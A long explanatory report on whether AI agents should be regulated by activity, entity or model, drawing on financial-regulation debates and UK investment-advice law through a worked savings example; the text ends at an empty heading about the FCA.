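# Regulating AI agents by what they do rather than who operates them

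## What it means for a rule to follow the activity or the organisation

Activity-based regulation of AI agents attaches legal duties to what an agent does, such as giving investment advice or moving money, whoever built or runs it. Its main rival, entity-based regulation, attaches duties to organisations because of what they are, such as banks or companies that spend more than a set sum on AI research. Model-based regulation bases duties on the AI model the agent runs on. Financial regulators argued over whether to regulate activities or entities long before AI agents existed, often under the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation". Writers on AI policy now face much the same choice, though they usually say "use-based" where financial regulators say "activity-based".

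### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from somebody, chooses its own steps and carries them out, using software tools and acting on outside systems. A system that opens a savings account for someone is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how the accounts work is not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued thirty widely used agents, each of which had to meet four criteria. The agent had to do most of its work without a person's input. It had to break a broad goal into smaller steps, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It had to change something outside the conversation, so it had to be able to write to a computer as well as read from it. It also had to cope with vague instructions and new tasks.

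The Microsoft-funded legal study *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates the goal, which the human user sets, from the means, which the agent picks and may change as it gets new information. The agent's actions can therefore surprise the user.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in consumer finance commissioned by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes five levels of how much a customer can hand over to software, using savings as an example. At the first level, the software summarises the terms of an account. At the second, it helps the customer compare products. At the third, it builds a plan for switching and asks for the customer's preferences. At the fourth, it prepares a transfer for the customer to approve. At the fifth, it acts within limits the customer set in advance, and the customer reviews the log afterwards.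 In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the review, 20% said they would definitely or probably use AI at the fifth level for their finances.

Every agent has a supply chain. The developer trains the underlying model. The deployer turns that model into an agent by connecting it to tools and setting its permissions, then puts it into service for itself or for customers. The user gives the agent a goal. The affected person at the end of the chain, such as the owner of a computer that the agent breaks into, feels the result but had no part in producing it.

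One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind its ChatGPT Agent and also builds the agent. HubSpot, a business software company, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets its business customers configure them. As Staufer and colleagues observe, the finished agent is then a joint product, and neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls or sees what the other contributed. HubSpot's reliance on another company's model is normal. Nearly all the agents in the index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers run their own models.

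The question "who operates this agent?" has at least three reasonable answers: the developer, the deployer and the user. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Mills uses "operator" for the human user at the lowest level of autonomy. Reed and colleagues complain that the EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer of an AI system and "deployer" for what most people would call the professional user.

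The choice of answer matters because developers, deployers and users know different things. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know the limits and common failures of their models but not how anyone will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm happens, but they are often smaller and less technically able than the developer. Users know best what they want the agent for but may know nothing about faults introduced by developers or deployers. A law that puts every duty on one of the three will make that party responsible for things it could not see or control. Reed and colleagues would still leave primary responsibility with the regulated user, such as a bank, and add duties for the others in proportion to what each knows and can prevent.

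### Four questions about any rule

People arguing about whom to regulate often treat four questions as one: what fact makes the rule apply (lawyers call this the trigger), who must then comply, what they must do and across how much of their business, and who checks. Checking can mean supervision, in which a regulator keeps examining a firm as it operates, or only that an official punishes a breach afterwards.

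SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024 that the governor vetoed, shows that a rule's trigger, the party it binds, its content and its enforcement can each change without the others. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sets out the bill's terms. The trigger was a property of the model, which had to have been trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and, under a later amendment, at a cost of at least $100 million. The developer would have had to have a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued for damages if a developer failed to take that care and such a harm followed. The paper also describes a variant that keeps the computing threshold as the trigger but widens the content, so that a company that has trained one such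 model takes on duties across its whole operation, including how it guards against sabotage by its own staff.

A rule can apply because of how an AI system is used and still impose duties on the organisation that built it. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, covered AI that made decisions with a material effect on a consumer's access to things like banking, insurance or a job. It required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments, with an exception for small businesses.

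### Three kinds of rule

An activity-based rule applies to anyone who carries out a defined activity. A speed limit, for example, binds all drivers, whatever their job or employer. In finance, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, give the example of a cap on the size of a loan relative to the value of the property or the borrower's income. The cap limits one type of lending, regardless of what else the lender does. Many activity-based rules in finance also apply regardless of the technology used, so the term "use-based", which writers on AI use, can mislead. The Texan bill applied only where somebody used AI, whereas a rule on investment advice also applies to a human adviser who uses none.

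An entity-based rule applies to an organisation because of characteristics such as its licence, size or spending, and covers its activities taken together. Banking is the standard example. A bank must hold a minimum amount of capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets. No single loan breaks that rule. The danger comes from the combination of what the bank lends and how it funds the lending, which a regulator can see only by looking at the whole firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to treat the largest AI developers in a similar way because they think the risk of a powerful AI system depends on how the company trains, tests, guards and runs it from day to day.

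They contrast this with medicines, where the requirements apply first to each drug. Regulators examine the product before it goes on sale, and once a batch has left the factory, the firm can seldom make it more dangerous. A model-based rule similarly applies because of a property of an AI model, most often the amount of computing power used to train it. This approach is weaker for AI models than for medicines, because a deployer can give a model new tools, and with them new powers to do harm, long after the developer has finished training it.

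### The regulatory perimeter

Speed limits apply automatically, but many activity-based rules in finance work by requiring permission to carry on an activity. The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need a regulator's permission, called authorisation, and activities that do not. In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids anyone to carry on the specified activities unless they are authorised or exempt. Mills stresses that the FCA can regulate the activity whether a bank, an insurer, a technology firm or "even a dentist" carries it on. The Treasury sets the perimeter, and the FCA may recommend changes to it.

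Two features of the boundary matter for agents. First, the activity must happen "by way of business", which Mills explains as meaning continuously and for commercial purposes, so a favour for a friend isn't covered. Second, the boundary separates kinds of help that look alike to a customer. Giving information about investments generally needs no permission, but a recommendation that takes account of the customer's circumstances is regulated advice and requires permission.

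Once the FCA has authorised a firm, the firm's duties extend well beyond the activity that required authorisation. Named senior managers become personally accountable for their parts of the business. The firm must also work towards good outcomes for its retail customers, under a rule called the Consumer Duty, and the FCA supervises it as a firm.

### One errand, three agents

Suppose a woman has £20,000 in an account that pays almost no interest, and she asks an AI agent to find a better place for it. The agent compares accounts, recommends an investment fund that suits her age and plans, opens an account to hold the fund, and orders the payment. The comparison is mostly information, but the recommendation looks like regulated advice. Opening the account and moving the money may also fall under rules on arranging investments and on payments.

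Three different providers could offer the agent that runs this errand. In the first case, her bank builds the agent on a model trained by an AI company and offers it in the bank's app. In the second, a large AI developer offers the agent in its own chat app. In the third, a hobbyist builds the agent on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and lets her use it for free. The table shows whom four sample rules would cover. The $1 billion figure comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative draft law, and the other rules are simplified versions of those described above.

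| Who offers the agent | Activity-based: permission to give investment advice | Entity-based: capital and governance rules for banks | Entity-based: duties for companies spending over $1 billion a year on advanced AI | Model-based: duties for models above a computing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her bank | The bank | The bank | The model's developer, if it spends enough | The model's developer, if the model is large enough |
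| A large AI developer | The developer, if the recommendation counts as advice | Nobody behind the agent | The developer | The developer, if the model is large enough |
| A hobbyist | Probably nobody, unless the hobbyist makes a business of it | Nobody behind the agent | The model's original developer, if it spends enough | The model's original developer, if the model is large enough |

The bank's agent is the easy case. The rules in every column may apply to somebody, but only the advice rule concerns whether the fund suits the customer. A bank can hold ample capital and still recommend a terrible fund. The duties on the model's developer would matter for a different kind of failure, such as a tendency to deceive that arose in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a model's users have little ability to detect such a tendency.

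With the AI developer's own agent, the doubt is about whether the activity is regulated. Mills holds that the UK's regime covers advice whatever technology delivers it, but he warns that general-purpose AI apps may shape people's financial decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. He urged the FCA to start a review of how the tests for advice and for business apply to these apps within three to six months. By his figures, about 9 million UK adults already ask them financial questions. Most of those conversations only provide information, but it is much harder to say that of an agent that names a fund and then buys it.

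The hobbyist's agent is the awkward case. The hobbyist isn't running a business, so they probably don't need permission. They are also not a bank and spend almost nothing, so rules aimed at banks or large spenders don't cover them. The company that trained the model may well have duties, but it played no part in what the hobbyist built and may never learn that the agent exists. If the hobbyist starts charging a monthly fee, the advice rule may apply even though the software hasn't changed.

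In all three runs the money ends up with a regulated firm, because somebody has to hold the account and run the fund. Mills sketches who might be liable under different arrangements. If a bank runs the agent, he names the bank. If an AI company's app does the work, he names the financial provider, with the AI company answerable for its own part as go-between. If the customer brings her own agent, the arrangement closest to the hobbyist's, the provider is responsible for carrying out the transaction and the customer for choosing where the money went, so she bears the loss if the fund was a bad choice.

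Staff at the International Monetary Fund drew a similar grid for finance, with kinds of firm on one side and kinds of activity on the other. A rule that covers one kind of firm misses an activity that moves to another kind, and a rule that covers one activity misses firms that take up a different one (IMF, 2014). With AI agents, the model can move too. The hobbyist's agent runs on a big company's model, but no entity-based rule would cover the hobbyist who deploys it.

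### Where the approaches overlap

The two kinds of rule are less separate than the table's columns make them look. Every activity-based rule needs a person or firm to be responsible for complying, because only a person or firm can fill in a form, pay a fine or appoint a compliance officer. Borio and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, say that financial stability rules in general "work through entities" while aiming in the end at activities. The distinction is even less clear in practice. The cap on property loans is activity-based by their definition, but in some countries it applies only to certain lenders, notably banks.

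Entity-based rules also depend on activities, because a legislator usually has to say what organisations do in order to say which ones a rule covers. Central Banking's *One-size-fits-all regulation won't meet fintech challenge*, an article on a paper by Fernando Restoy of the Financial Stability Institute, gives deposit-taking banks as its example of a group under entity-based rules, and taking deposits is an activity. Similarly, the specimen law from Ball and Ramakrishnan covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on "covered artificial intelligence research and development", which a separate clause defines as the activity of developing or training broadly capable models. Doubts about whether lawmakers can define AI activities precisely enough therefore apply to this trigger too, though the high spending threshold excludes most borderline cases.

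Legislatures also mix the approaches within one statute. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the EU AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice, or because of its role in a product already covered by EU safety law. Lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act divides the duties among the provider of the model, the provider of the system and the professional user. The high-risk duties will start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

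The two approaches still differ, but writers on finance and writers on AI define the difference in different ways. Borio and colleagues sort rules by content. They call a rule activity-based if regulators set its strictness by looking at one activity alone, and entity-based if regulators look at a combination of activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan sort mainly by what triggers the rule. Suppose anyone who gives investment advice must hold capital in proportion to the whole of their business. An activity triggers this rule, yet Borio and colleagues would class it as entity-based. Experience with bank capital is therefore good evidence on how much of a firm's business a duty should cover, but much weaker evidence on whether a spending threshold identifies the right AI companies.

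## How financial regulators argued over activities and entities

The slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation" came from the financial industry, and regulators later adopted it. In *Regulating fintech*, a speech to a European Parliament working group, Fernando Restoy (2021) explained what each side wanted from it. He chaired the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own.

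Banks had "big techs" in mind, large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Amazon that have moved into finance. A bank's payments subsidiary typically has to meet prudential rules, which exist to keep a firm solvent and able to pay what it owes, but a technology company offering the same service doesn't. Banks saw that as an unfair advantage. Regulators cared more about arbitrage, and wanted to stop firms outside the regulatory perimeter from carrying on activities inside it.

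A government could satisfy the banks by relaxing the rules on them, which would remove the unfairness but leave the public with less protection when a bank gets into trouble. Under the banks' version of the slogan, fintechs, the younger firms that build financial services on new technology, might have to follow rules designed for deposit-holding institutions even if they hold no deposits.

The slogan was also applied to crypto-assets. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep its value steady, usually against a currency such as the dollar. Holding one is a bit like having a bank deposit or a share in a money market fund. Ehrentraud, Evans and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Big tech regulation* that these activities should get comparable treatment to the extent that they are alike. In practice, governments tried to achieve this by limiting which kinds of firm could issue the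 tokens. The EU's draft regulation on crypto-assets would let only banks and e-money institutions issue tokens that track a single official currency. In November 2021 a group of US financial regulators, led by the Treasury, recommended that Congress allow only insured deposit-takers to issue payment stablecoins and limit their ties to commercial companies. Both proposals would regulate the activity by requiring a licence that imposes duties on the whole firm.

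### What fails first

Borio and colleagues wrote their August 2022 paper because they thought imprecise language had spoiled the debate. They begin by applying their definitions, introduced in the previous section, to existing rules. A reliability standard for payment services is activity-based if it applies regardless of the provider's other business. A rule that an investment fund must hold enough easily sold assets to repay investors who leave is entity-based, because it depends on the fund's whole balance sheet.

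Some rules are less obviously activity-based or entity-based. When lending grows too fast across an economy, regulators can make banks hold extra capital, called the countercyclical buffer. Borio and colleagues class this requirement as entity-based, even though economy-wide lending triggers it, because the amount each bank must hold depends on its whole balance sheet. They class a temporary limit on withdrawals from investment funds as activity-based if market-wide events trigger it.

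Next they ask whether the trouble starts with the activity or with a firm that performs it. Sometimes an activity breaks down even though the firms performing it remain healthy. An activity-based rule is then the better choice, provided that regulators can control the activity without looking at the rest of each firm. In other cases the activity stops because a firm that performs it has failed, and regulators need to make the firm itself safer.

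Derivatives trading in March 2020 shows how an activity can suffer even when each firm acts sensibly. Derivatives traders must post collateral, called margin, against possible losses. When markets became turbulent, the margin rules led each firm to protect its own cash. Borio and colleagues explain that this can damage the trading that all the firms depend on. The margin rules were already activity-based, but regulators had set them with little regard for the system as a whole, so choosing the right kind of rule isn't enough.

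The main argument for regulating the whole firm comes from banking. Suppose two lenders each make £100 million of loans. One lends only its owners' money. The other is a bank that has £95 million from depositors and £5 million from its owners. Borrowers default, and each lender loses £6 million. The first lender's owners are poorer, but nobody else has to lose money. The bank owes its depositors £95 million and has only £94 million of loans left to pay them with. The two lenders made identical loans, so a rule based only on the lending would treat them the same.

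This is the danger of leverage, or investing with borrowed money. Banks also have a liquidity mismatch, because depositors can ask for their money today while borrowers may have years to repay. Both dangers come from combining activities, so Borio and colleagues put entity-based rules at the core of financial stability regulation. They still see value in using activity-based rules alongside them. For example, a cap on the size of property loans reduces the number that go bad, and bank capital absorbs losses from those that still do.

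Their definition of a firm's failure is wider than the example suggests, covering both insolvency and any disruption to the firm's functioning that may affect financial stability. A payments company that is solvent but offline for a week could count as having failed. This part of the framework matters most for AI because software companies can do a lot of damage without running out of money.

Borio and colleagues find the slogan's "same risk" ambiguous, because it could refer to the failure of a firm, of one activity or of several. They also conclude that anyone who says "same activity" is assuming, without argument, that an activity-based rule is the answer. They would prefer to say that the same risk calls for the same rule, activity-based or entity-based, whichever suits the risk. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules internationally, described its approach to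 investment funds as activity-based, but Borio and colleagues find that important rules for funds, such as minimum liquidity requirements, are entity-based.

### Why stability and fair competition come apart

Borio and colleagues dispute the common assumption that activity-based rules treat all competitors alike, based on what regulators are trying to protect. Microprudential rules are meant to keep each firm sound on its own, while macroprudential rules are meant to keep the whole system stable and so should be stricter for firms whose failure would do more damage.

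Suppose one company handles 60% of a country's payments and a dozen small companies share the rest. A uniform reliability standard might make an outage equally likely at each of them, but an outage at the largest company would stop most payments, while one at a small company would stop only a few. A regulator concerned with stability would therefore set a higher standard for the largest company. The rule would still be activity-based, because it would depend only on the payments each company handles, even though it would deliberately put the largest company at a disadvantage.

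Equal treatment and stability therefore need separate arguments. A bank may be right that a technology company's lighter rules distort competition between them, but that doesn't show that the technology company threatens the financial system. Restoy similarly calls a level playing field a key aim for authorities but not the overriding one, and he thinks different rules for different firms are fair if they address different risks.

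### Restoy's case for more entity-based rules

Restoy proposed choosing the approach by policy aim. For consumer protection and the prevention of money laundering, he saw no reason to treat providers of the same service differently, so he favoured activity-based rules, but he found that these largely existed already. Big techs that offered payments, credit or wealth management held licences for those services, with much the same duties as banks, though supervisors sometimes enforced the duties more strictly against banks. Moving further towards activity-based rules would therefore add little in these areas.

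He thought financial stability and competition were different because the risks came from combinations of activities. His paper *Fintech regulation* (2021), published four months before the speech, had found little room to harmonise rules further without harming more important goals. He wanted more entity-based rules for big techs and argued against replacing the existing ones for banks.

The argument depends on how big techs grow. A company that runs a shopping site or a messaging app collects data about its users. The data help it improve its services and offer new ones, which attract more users, who generate more data. BIS economists call this the "data network activities" loop. The loop can make a company large in payments or credit very quickly, perhaps before regulators have decided whether it is important.

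Restoy drew two conclusions, one about operational resilience and one about market power. Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep its services running when something goes wrong. A failure at a big tech might interrupt both its own payment service and the cloud computing that banks use to run theirs. Checking only the payments subsidiary would miss that risk, so he suggested that regulators might need to examine the whole group, as they do with banks. On market power, competition authorities mostly act case by case and after the event, when a rival may already have disappeared. Restoy wanted limits set in advance on how big techs use data and bundle services. He pointed to the EU's proposed Digital Markets Act, and to China, where the authorities had pushed Ant Group and Tencent to become financial holding companies, a legal form that brings a whole financial group under supervision.

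His case for operational resilience rules was mainly about what could happen. He gave no example in the speech of a big tech outage that spread through the financial system, and he acknowledged that the main big techs in the EU and the US typically held no banking licence. The claim that some risks belong to the group is still strong, because businesses that share a data centre are all exposed to its failure, even if it has never failed. It is harder to say how much regulation that risk justifies.

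### Two ways to regulate a technology group

In October 2022, Ehrentraud, Restoy and two co-authors developed the argument into options for regulation. They observed that financial rules generally apply to the legal entity that holds the licence. A big tech company's payments subsidiary has to comply, but the customer database and computer systems it shares with the rest of the group may lie outside the supervisor's reach. The supervisor may even lack the legal power to ask about them, and outsiders can't work out from published information how these groups function.

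One option is segregation, which would require the group to separate its financial business from everything else and meet requirements on anything the two sides still share, such as data or computer systems. Ehrentraud and colleagues call this the simpler and bolder choice. It gives the supervisor a clearly defined firm to oversee, without applying financial rules to a shopping site or a social network.

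However, the separation may remove the benefits customers get from having a big tech in finance. These companies use data from their other services to tailor products and judge who can repay a loan. Borio and colleagues also suggest placing financial activities in designated subsidiaries, but note that firewalls and limits on sharing data could undermine the business model. They think proper limits on data will probably be necessary anyway.

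The other option, inclusion, would leave the group together and create a new regulatory category for big techs with significant financial activities. Duties would apply to the whole group, including the parent company, and most would concern governance, the treatment of customers and operational resilience. Capital requirements would be less important than they are for banks, because most of the dangers that Ehrentraud and colleagues identify come from how the group behaves and how its parts depend on each other.

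Regulators can fit inclusion more closely to those dangers, but it is much harder for them to carry out. They would have to understand a whole technology group, with many subsidiaries in many countries, and agree with foreign regulators on who is responsible for what. Ehrentraud and colleagues expect such difficulties with any entity-based rule for big techs. Segregation would reduce these difficulties because the supervisor would have less to understand. Regulators can combine the two options to some extent, for example by separating the financial business and also placing some duties on the parent.

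Neither option fits well for a technology company that sells computing to banks but offers no financial services itself. It has no financial business to separate, and it wouldn't meet the condition for the new category. When Ehrentraud and colleagues wrote, most regulators could reach such suppliers only through the banks, for instance by requiring contracts that let the regulator inspect the supplier. The EU, however, was proposing to supervise critical suppliers directly under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. A company that provides the model behind a bank's AI agent looks more like one of these suppliers than like Ant Group.

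### The American council that went back and forth

The US offers a long-running example of the same argument inside one institution. After the crisis of 2008, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), in which the heads of the main financial regulators meet under the Treasury Secretary. The Council received one power of each kind, but they are very unequal. It can designate an individual nonbank, a financial company that isn't a bank, for supervision by the Federal Reserve. On activities it can only make recommendations to other regulators, which don't bind them, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018) points out. ("SIFI" stands for systemically important financial institution.)

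In April 2012, the Council set out its first procedures for designating firms. It designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, but MetLife sued and won.

In December 2019 the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) decided to look at risky activities before considering individual firms. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) gives the reasons. Looking at activities would catch risks across the whole system and avoid distorting competition by putting extra burdens on one company. Existing regulators also knew the firms and products better than the Council did. The Council would consider designating a firm only in rare cases, such as when the dangerous activity lay outside every financial regulator's authority. Before designating a firm, it would weigh the costs against the benefits and assess how likely the firm was to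 get into serious trouble.

In November 2023 the Council dropped the fixed order because its members had concluded that following one made it harder to respond to threats wherever they came from. The Council also removed the cost-benefit test and the assessment of how likely a firm was to get into trouble.

On 25 March 2026 FSOC voted unanimously to propose restoring most of its 2019 approach, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026). FSOC would first monitor markets for risky products, activities and practices, then work with the existing regulators to deal with them. It could ask a regulator to explain its plans in writing. Designating a firm would require a threat of "severe damage" to the wider economy, a higher bar than in 2023. FSOC would also tell a firm under review what the firm or its regulators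 could do to remove the threat, and would generally expect them to do so within 180 days. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) calls this step an "off-ramp".

The Council's reasons have changed somewhat since 2019. It now gives more weight to economic growth and would treat unduly burdensome regulation as a possible risk to stability in itself. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, objects in *AFR Opposes Risky Effort to Weaken FSOC Oversight of Nonbanks* (2026) that the proposed change would increase the danger to the financial system at a time when the administration's own officials worry that trouble at nonbanks could spread.

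The proposal wasn't final in July 2026, when the Council heard a summary of the public comments, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), a news report on the 29 September meeting, lists fraud, bank supervision and the Council's budget among the topics, but not the guidance. The 2023 guidance remains in effect until the Council adopts a final version.

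The Council uses "activities-based" differently from Borio and colleagues, mainly to describe the order in which it will try its tools. A regulator that receives a warning from the Council may respond by tightening its supervision of whole companies, which Borio and colleagues would call entity-based. MetLife's victory in court suggests that a power to pick out AI companies one at a time would be vulnerable if each company could challenge the decision. A threshold written into law, such as a level of spending, avoids the need for company-by-company decisions.

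### What carries over to AI agents

The bank-capital argument for entity-based rules mostly doesn't apply to AI agents. An agent has no depositors or debts. If it loses a customer's savings, the loss falls on the customer or on a firm that has to compensate her. A bank that runs an agent still has a balance sheet, but capital rules already cover the bank. Anyone who wants entity-based rules for AI developers because banks have them therefore needs a reason other than leverage or the liquidity mismatch.

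The wide definition of failure gives a better reason to place duties on the developer as an organisation. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued run on models from three companies. If one of those companies has an outage or releases a seriously faulty update, agents at many different firms could stop or go wrong on the same day, even if each firm had followed every rule on its own activity. An activity-based rule could make each firm keep a backup, but none of them could repair the model or know how many others relied on it. This is close to Restoy's worry about cloud computing.

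The reason is stronger when deployers can't easily switch models. An outage at a developer is an inconvenience for a bank that can move its agent to another company's model within an hour, but a much bigger problem for a bank that has spent a year adapting and testing its agent on that developer's model. A bank that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers can carry on if the developer goes bankrupt, though it still shares any flaw in the model with everyone else who downloaded it.

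Agents could also cause trouble when no company has failed. The woman with £20,000 in savings might let her agent move the money whenever it finds a better rate. One such agent does no harm, but if a million of them moved money out of the same bank in one afternoon, they could cause a run, even though each had done what its user wanted. By the test Borio and colleagues use, this would call for a rule on the activity, perhaps a limit on how fast automated transfers can leave an account. Checking each developer's safety procedures wouldn't reveal the problem, because nothing would be wrong with any single agent.

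The biggest difference between finance and AI is whether one firm holds the whole dangerous combination. A bank both takes deposits and makes loans, so a supervisor can see the mix by examining that bank. With an agent like HubSpot's, the developer, the deployer and the customer each hold only part of the combination. An entity-based rule for the developer can cover how it trains and guards the model, since the developer controls those things, but unlike capital rules for a bank, it can't take account of everything that makes the agent risky.

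Restoy's method of sorting rules by policy aim is easier to transfer to AI agents than the financial rules themselves. A customer who gets bad investment advice needs the same consumer protection whoever built the agent, but a flaw in a model that thousands of firms use is a matter for the company that trained it. Some writers on AI have proposed a similar mix of activity-based and entity-based rules for model suppliers, which a later section covers.

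The Oversight Council's approach of starting with activities works only if some regulator already has authority over the activity and can tighten its rules before harm occurs. An agent that gives financial advice in the UK meets this condition because the FCA regulates advice. Breaking into computers does not, since no regulator grants permission for it and criminal law mostly applies after the damage is done. Even in 2019, when it most favoured activities, the Council kept the option of designating individual firms to address dangers outside any financial regulator's authority.

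## The case for regulating what the agent does

Suppose the woman with £20,000 follows her agent's recommendation, the fund falls by 30%, and she needs the money next spring for a deposit on a house. She is £6,000 short because the agent recommended a risky investment to someone who couldn't wait for it to recover. Her loss is the same whether the agent came from her bank, a large AI developer or a start-up with four employees. Because the harm came from an unsuitable recommendation, people who favour activity-based rules want the legal duty to apply to whoever makes the recommendation. Restoy took much the same view of consumer protection in finance generally.

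They also want competitors to compete on equal terms. Checking whether a fund suits a customer costs money. If only banks had to do it, a technology company could skip the checks and undercut them, and customers would move to the agents that protected them least. Aveni's *does agentic ai count as regulated advice*, a blog post from a company that sells AI to financial firms, accepts that clearer rules could help regulated firms and general-purpose AI providers compete more equally. It also warns that drawing the regulatory boundary too widely or too early could make it harder for firms to use AI to offer cheaper help.

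Much of the law needed for this approach also already exists. Rules on financial advice, misleading sales claims and personal data predate AI agents, whereas SB 1047 would have created new duties for AI developers but was vetoed by the governor. The FCA says it doesn't plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on its existing frameworks. At a parliamentary event described in DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made the same point about consumer and competition law, saying that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do.

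Activity-based rules also leave harmless uses alone. The same model can pick a fund, plan a holiday or tidy up a spreadsheet, and a rule on investment advice adds no cost to the last two. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks and other financial firms, wants regulators' expectations of agents to be proportionate, risk-based and aimed at "specific points of genuine uncertainty". Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The argument is strongest for agents with a narrow job. A company whose app can be used to discuss any topic has to work out which conversations amount to advice, even if only one in a thousand does.

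Finally, supporters say that a rule about an activity can survive changes in technology. A threshold of 10^26 computing operations may cover the wrong models once developers learn to train powerful ones with less computing, whereas a rule against bad recommendations applies however the model was trained. British experience mostly supports this. The UK's legal definition of investment advice dates from 2001, and the FCA later applied it, without a separate law, to "robo-advisers", websites that recommend a portfolio after a customer fills in a questionnaire.

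Business models can still change faster than the definitions. Buy-now-pay-later lending grew in Britain under an old exemption for short, interest-free credit. A review for the FCA recommended regulating it in February 2021, but the Treasury didn't make the necessary order until July 2025, with a start date of July 2026. The process took more than five years even though the Treasury didn't need a new Act of Parliament.

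### From the errand to the licence

Section 19 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which lawyers call the general prohibition, bans any "person" from carrying on a regulated activity, or claiming to, without authorisation or an exemption. "Person" includes companies but not software, so an agent can neither break the prohibition nor apply for permission. The legal question is always which person is carrying on the activity through the agent. That is the bank when the woman's bank offers the agent, and probably the developer when a large AI developer offers it in its own app. The Act has no special provision for an agent that one company builds on another company's model, but the company that offers the service to the customer is the natural candidate.

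The exemption lets a technology company do regulated business without its own licence. The company can become the "appointed representative" of an authorised firm, which must accept responsibility in writing for the regulated business it allows the company to do. A start-up could offer the savings agent this way, and the authorised firm would answer to the FCA for the agent's recommendations.

The next step is to check whether the agent's work is a regulated activity. Under section 22 of the Act, an activity is regulated if it is of a specified kind, is carried on by way of business and, in most cases, relates to a specified kind of investment. The Regulated Activities Order of 2001 lists the specified kinds. The table applies that list to the woman's errand and adds a final task for an agent that keeps looking after her money.

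| What the agent does | Probable treatment in UK law |
|---|---|
| Explains how savings accounts and funds differ | Information, which needs no permission |
| Recommends a particular cash savings account | Outside the rule on investment advice, which doesn't cover deposits |
| Recommends a particular fund | Advising on investments |
| Sets up the purchase of the fund | Arranging deals in investments |
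| Orders payment from her account at another bank | A payment service, under separate regulations |
| Later switches her between funds without asking | Managing investments |

Some of the results are surprising. If the agent tells her to move her £20,000 to a savings account that pays 4%, that isn't investment advice, although the bank needs permission to take the deposit. If it tells her that shares have usually beaten cash over twenty years, that is generic advice, because it isn't about a particular investment.

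The test for advice also depends on who is giving it. Since 2018, most firms that are already authorised have needed permission to advise only when they make a "personal recommendation", which is one they present as suitable for the customer or base on her circumstances. The test is wider for an unauthorised company, where an opinion on the merits of buying a particular fund can be enough. An unlicensed developer could therefore need authorisation to give an answer that a bank could give without permission to advise. This small departure from equal terms disadvantages the company that the regulator knows least about.

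The Order excludes businesses that merely provide the means for the parties to a deal to communicate, which protects a phone company when a customer rings her broker. A developer might argue that it too only passes messages between the woman and the fund company, but the exclusion would be hard to extend to an agent that chose the fund, filled in the form and submitted the order.

The last row of the table, managing investments, is the most important for agents. It means looking after somebody else's assets with discretion over what to buy and sell. An agent at the fourth of Mills's levels leaves the final decision to the customer, while one at the fifth doesn't. A single change in the settings may be enough to move an agent from the fourth level to the fifth, but it could turn a company that arranges deals into one that manages investments, which needs a different permission.

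The Payment Services Regulations 2017 separately require authorisation or registration for services such as starting a payment from a customer's account at another bank. A developer could avoid investment advice and still need permission because its agent moves the money.

The activity must also happen by way of business. For advising on and arranging investments, the test under a 2001 Treasury order is whether the person carries on the business of doing those things. The bank clearly meets this test. The commercial benefit can be indirect, so the large developer can't rely on its app being free. Free users may later pay for a subscription or see advertising. Even the hobbyist would probably meet the test if a fund platform paid them a commission on every new account, although users paid nothing.

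If the developer does need permission, it must satisfy the FCA before it begins that it meets the Act's minimum standards, called threshold conditions. It needs adequate money, staff and systems, suitable managers, and a business model it can run soundly. The FCA must also be able to supervise it effectively. The FCA grants permission for particular activities, so a developer with permission to advise and arrange still can't manage investments.

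Once authorised, the company has much more specific duties. To recommend a fund, it must find out about the woman's knowledge and experience, her finances, her aims, and how much risk she is willing and able to take. An agent that asked when she needed the money would have learned about the house deposit, and its provider shouldn't then have let it recommend a fund that could fall by 30%. If something goes wrong, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the company to compensate her. The ombudsman normally can't take complaints about unauthorised providers, so the licence helps her mainly when the advice is bad.

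### What the FCA told agent builders in November 2026

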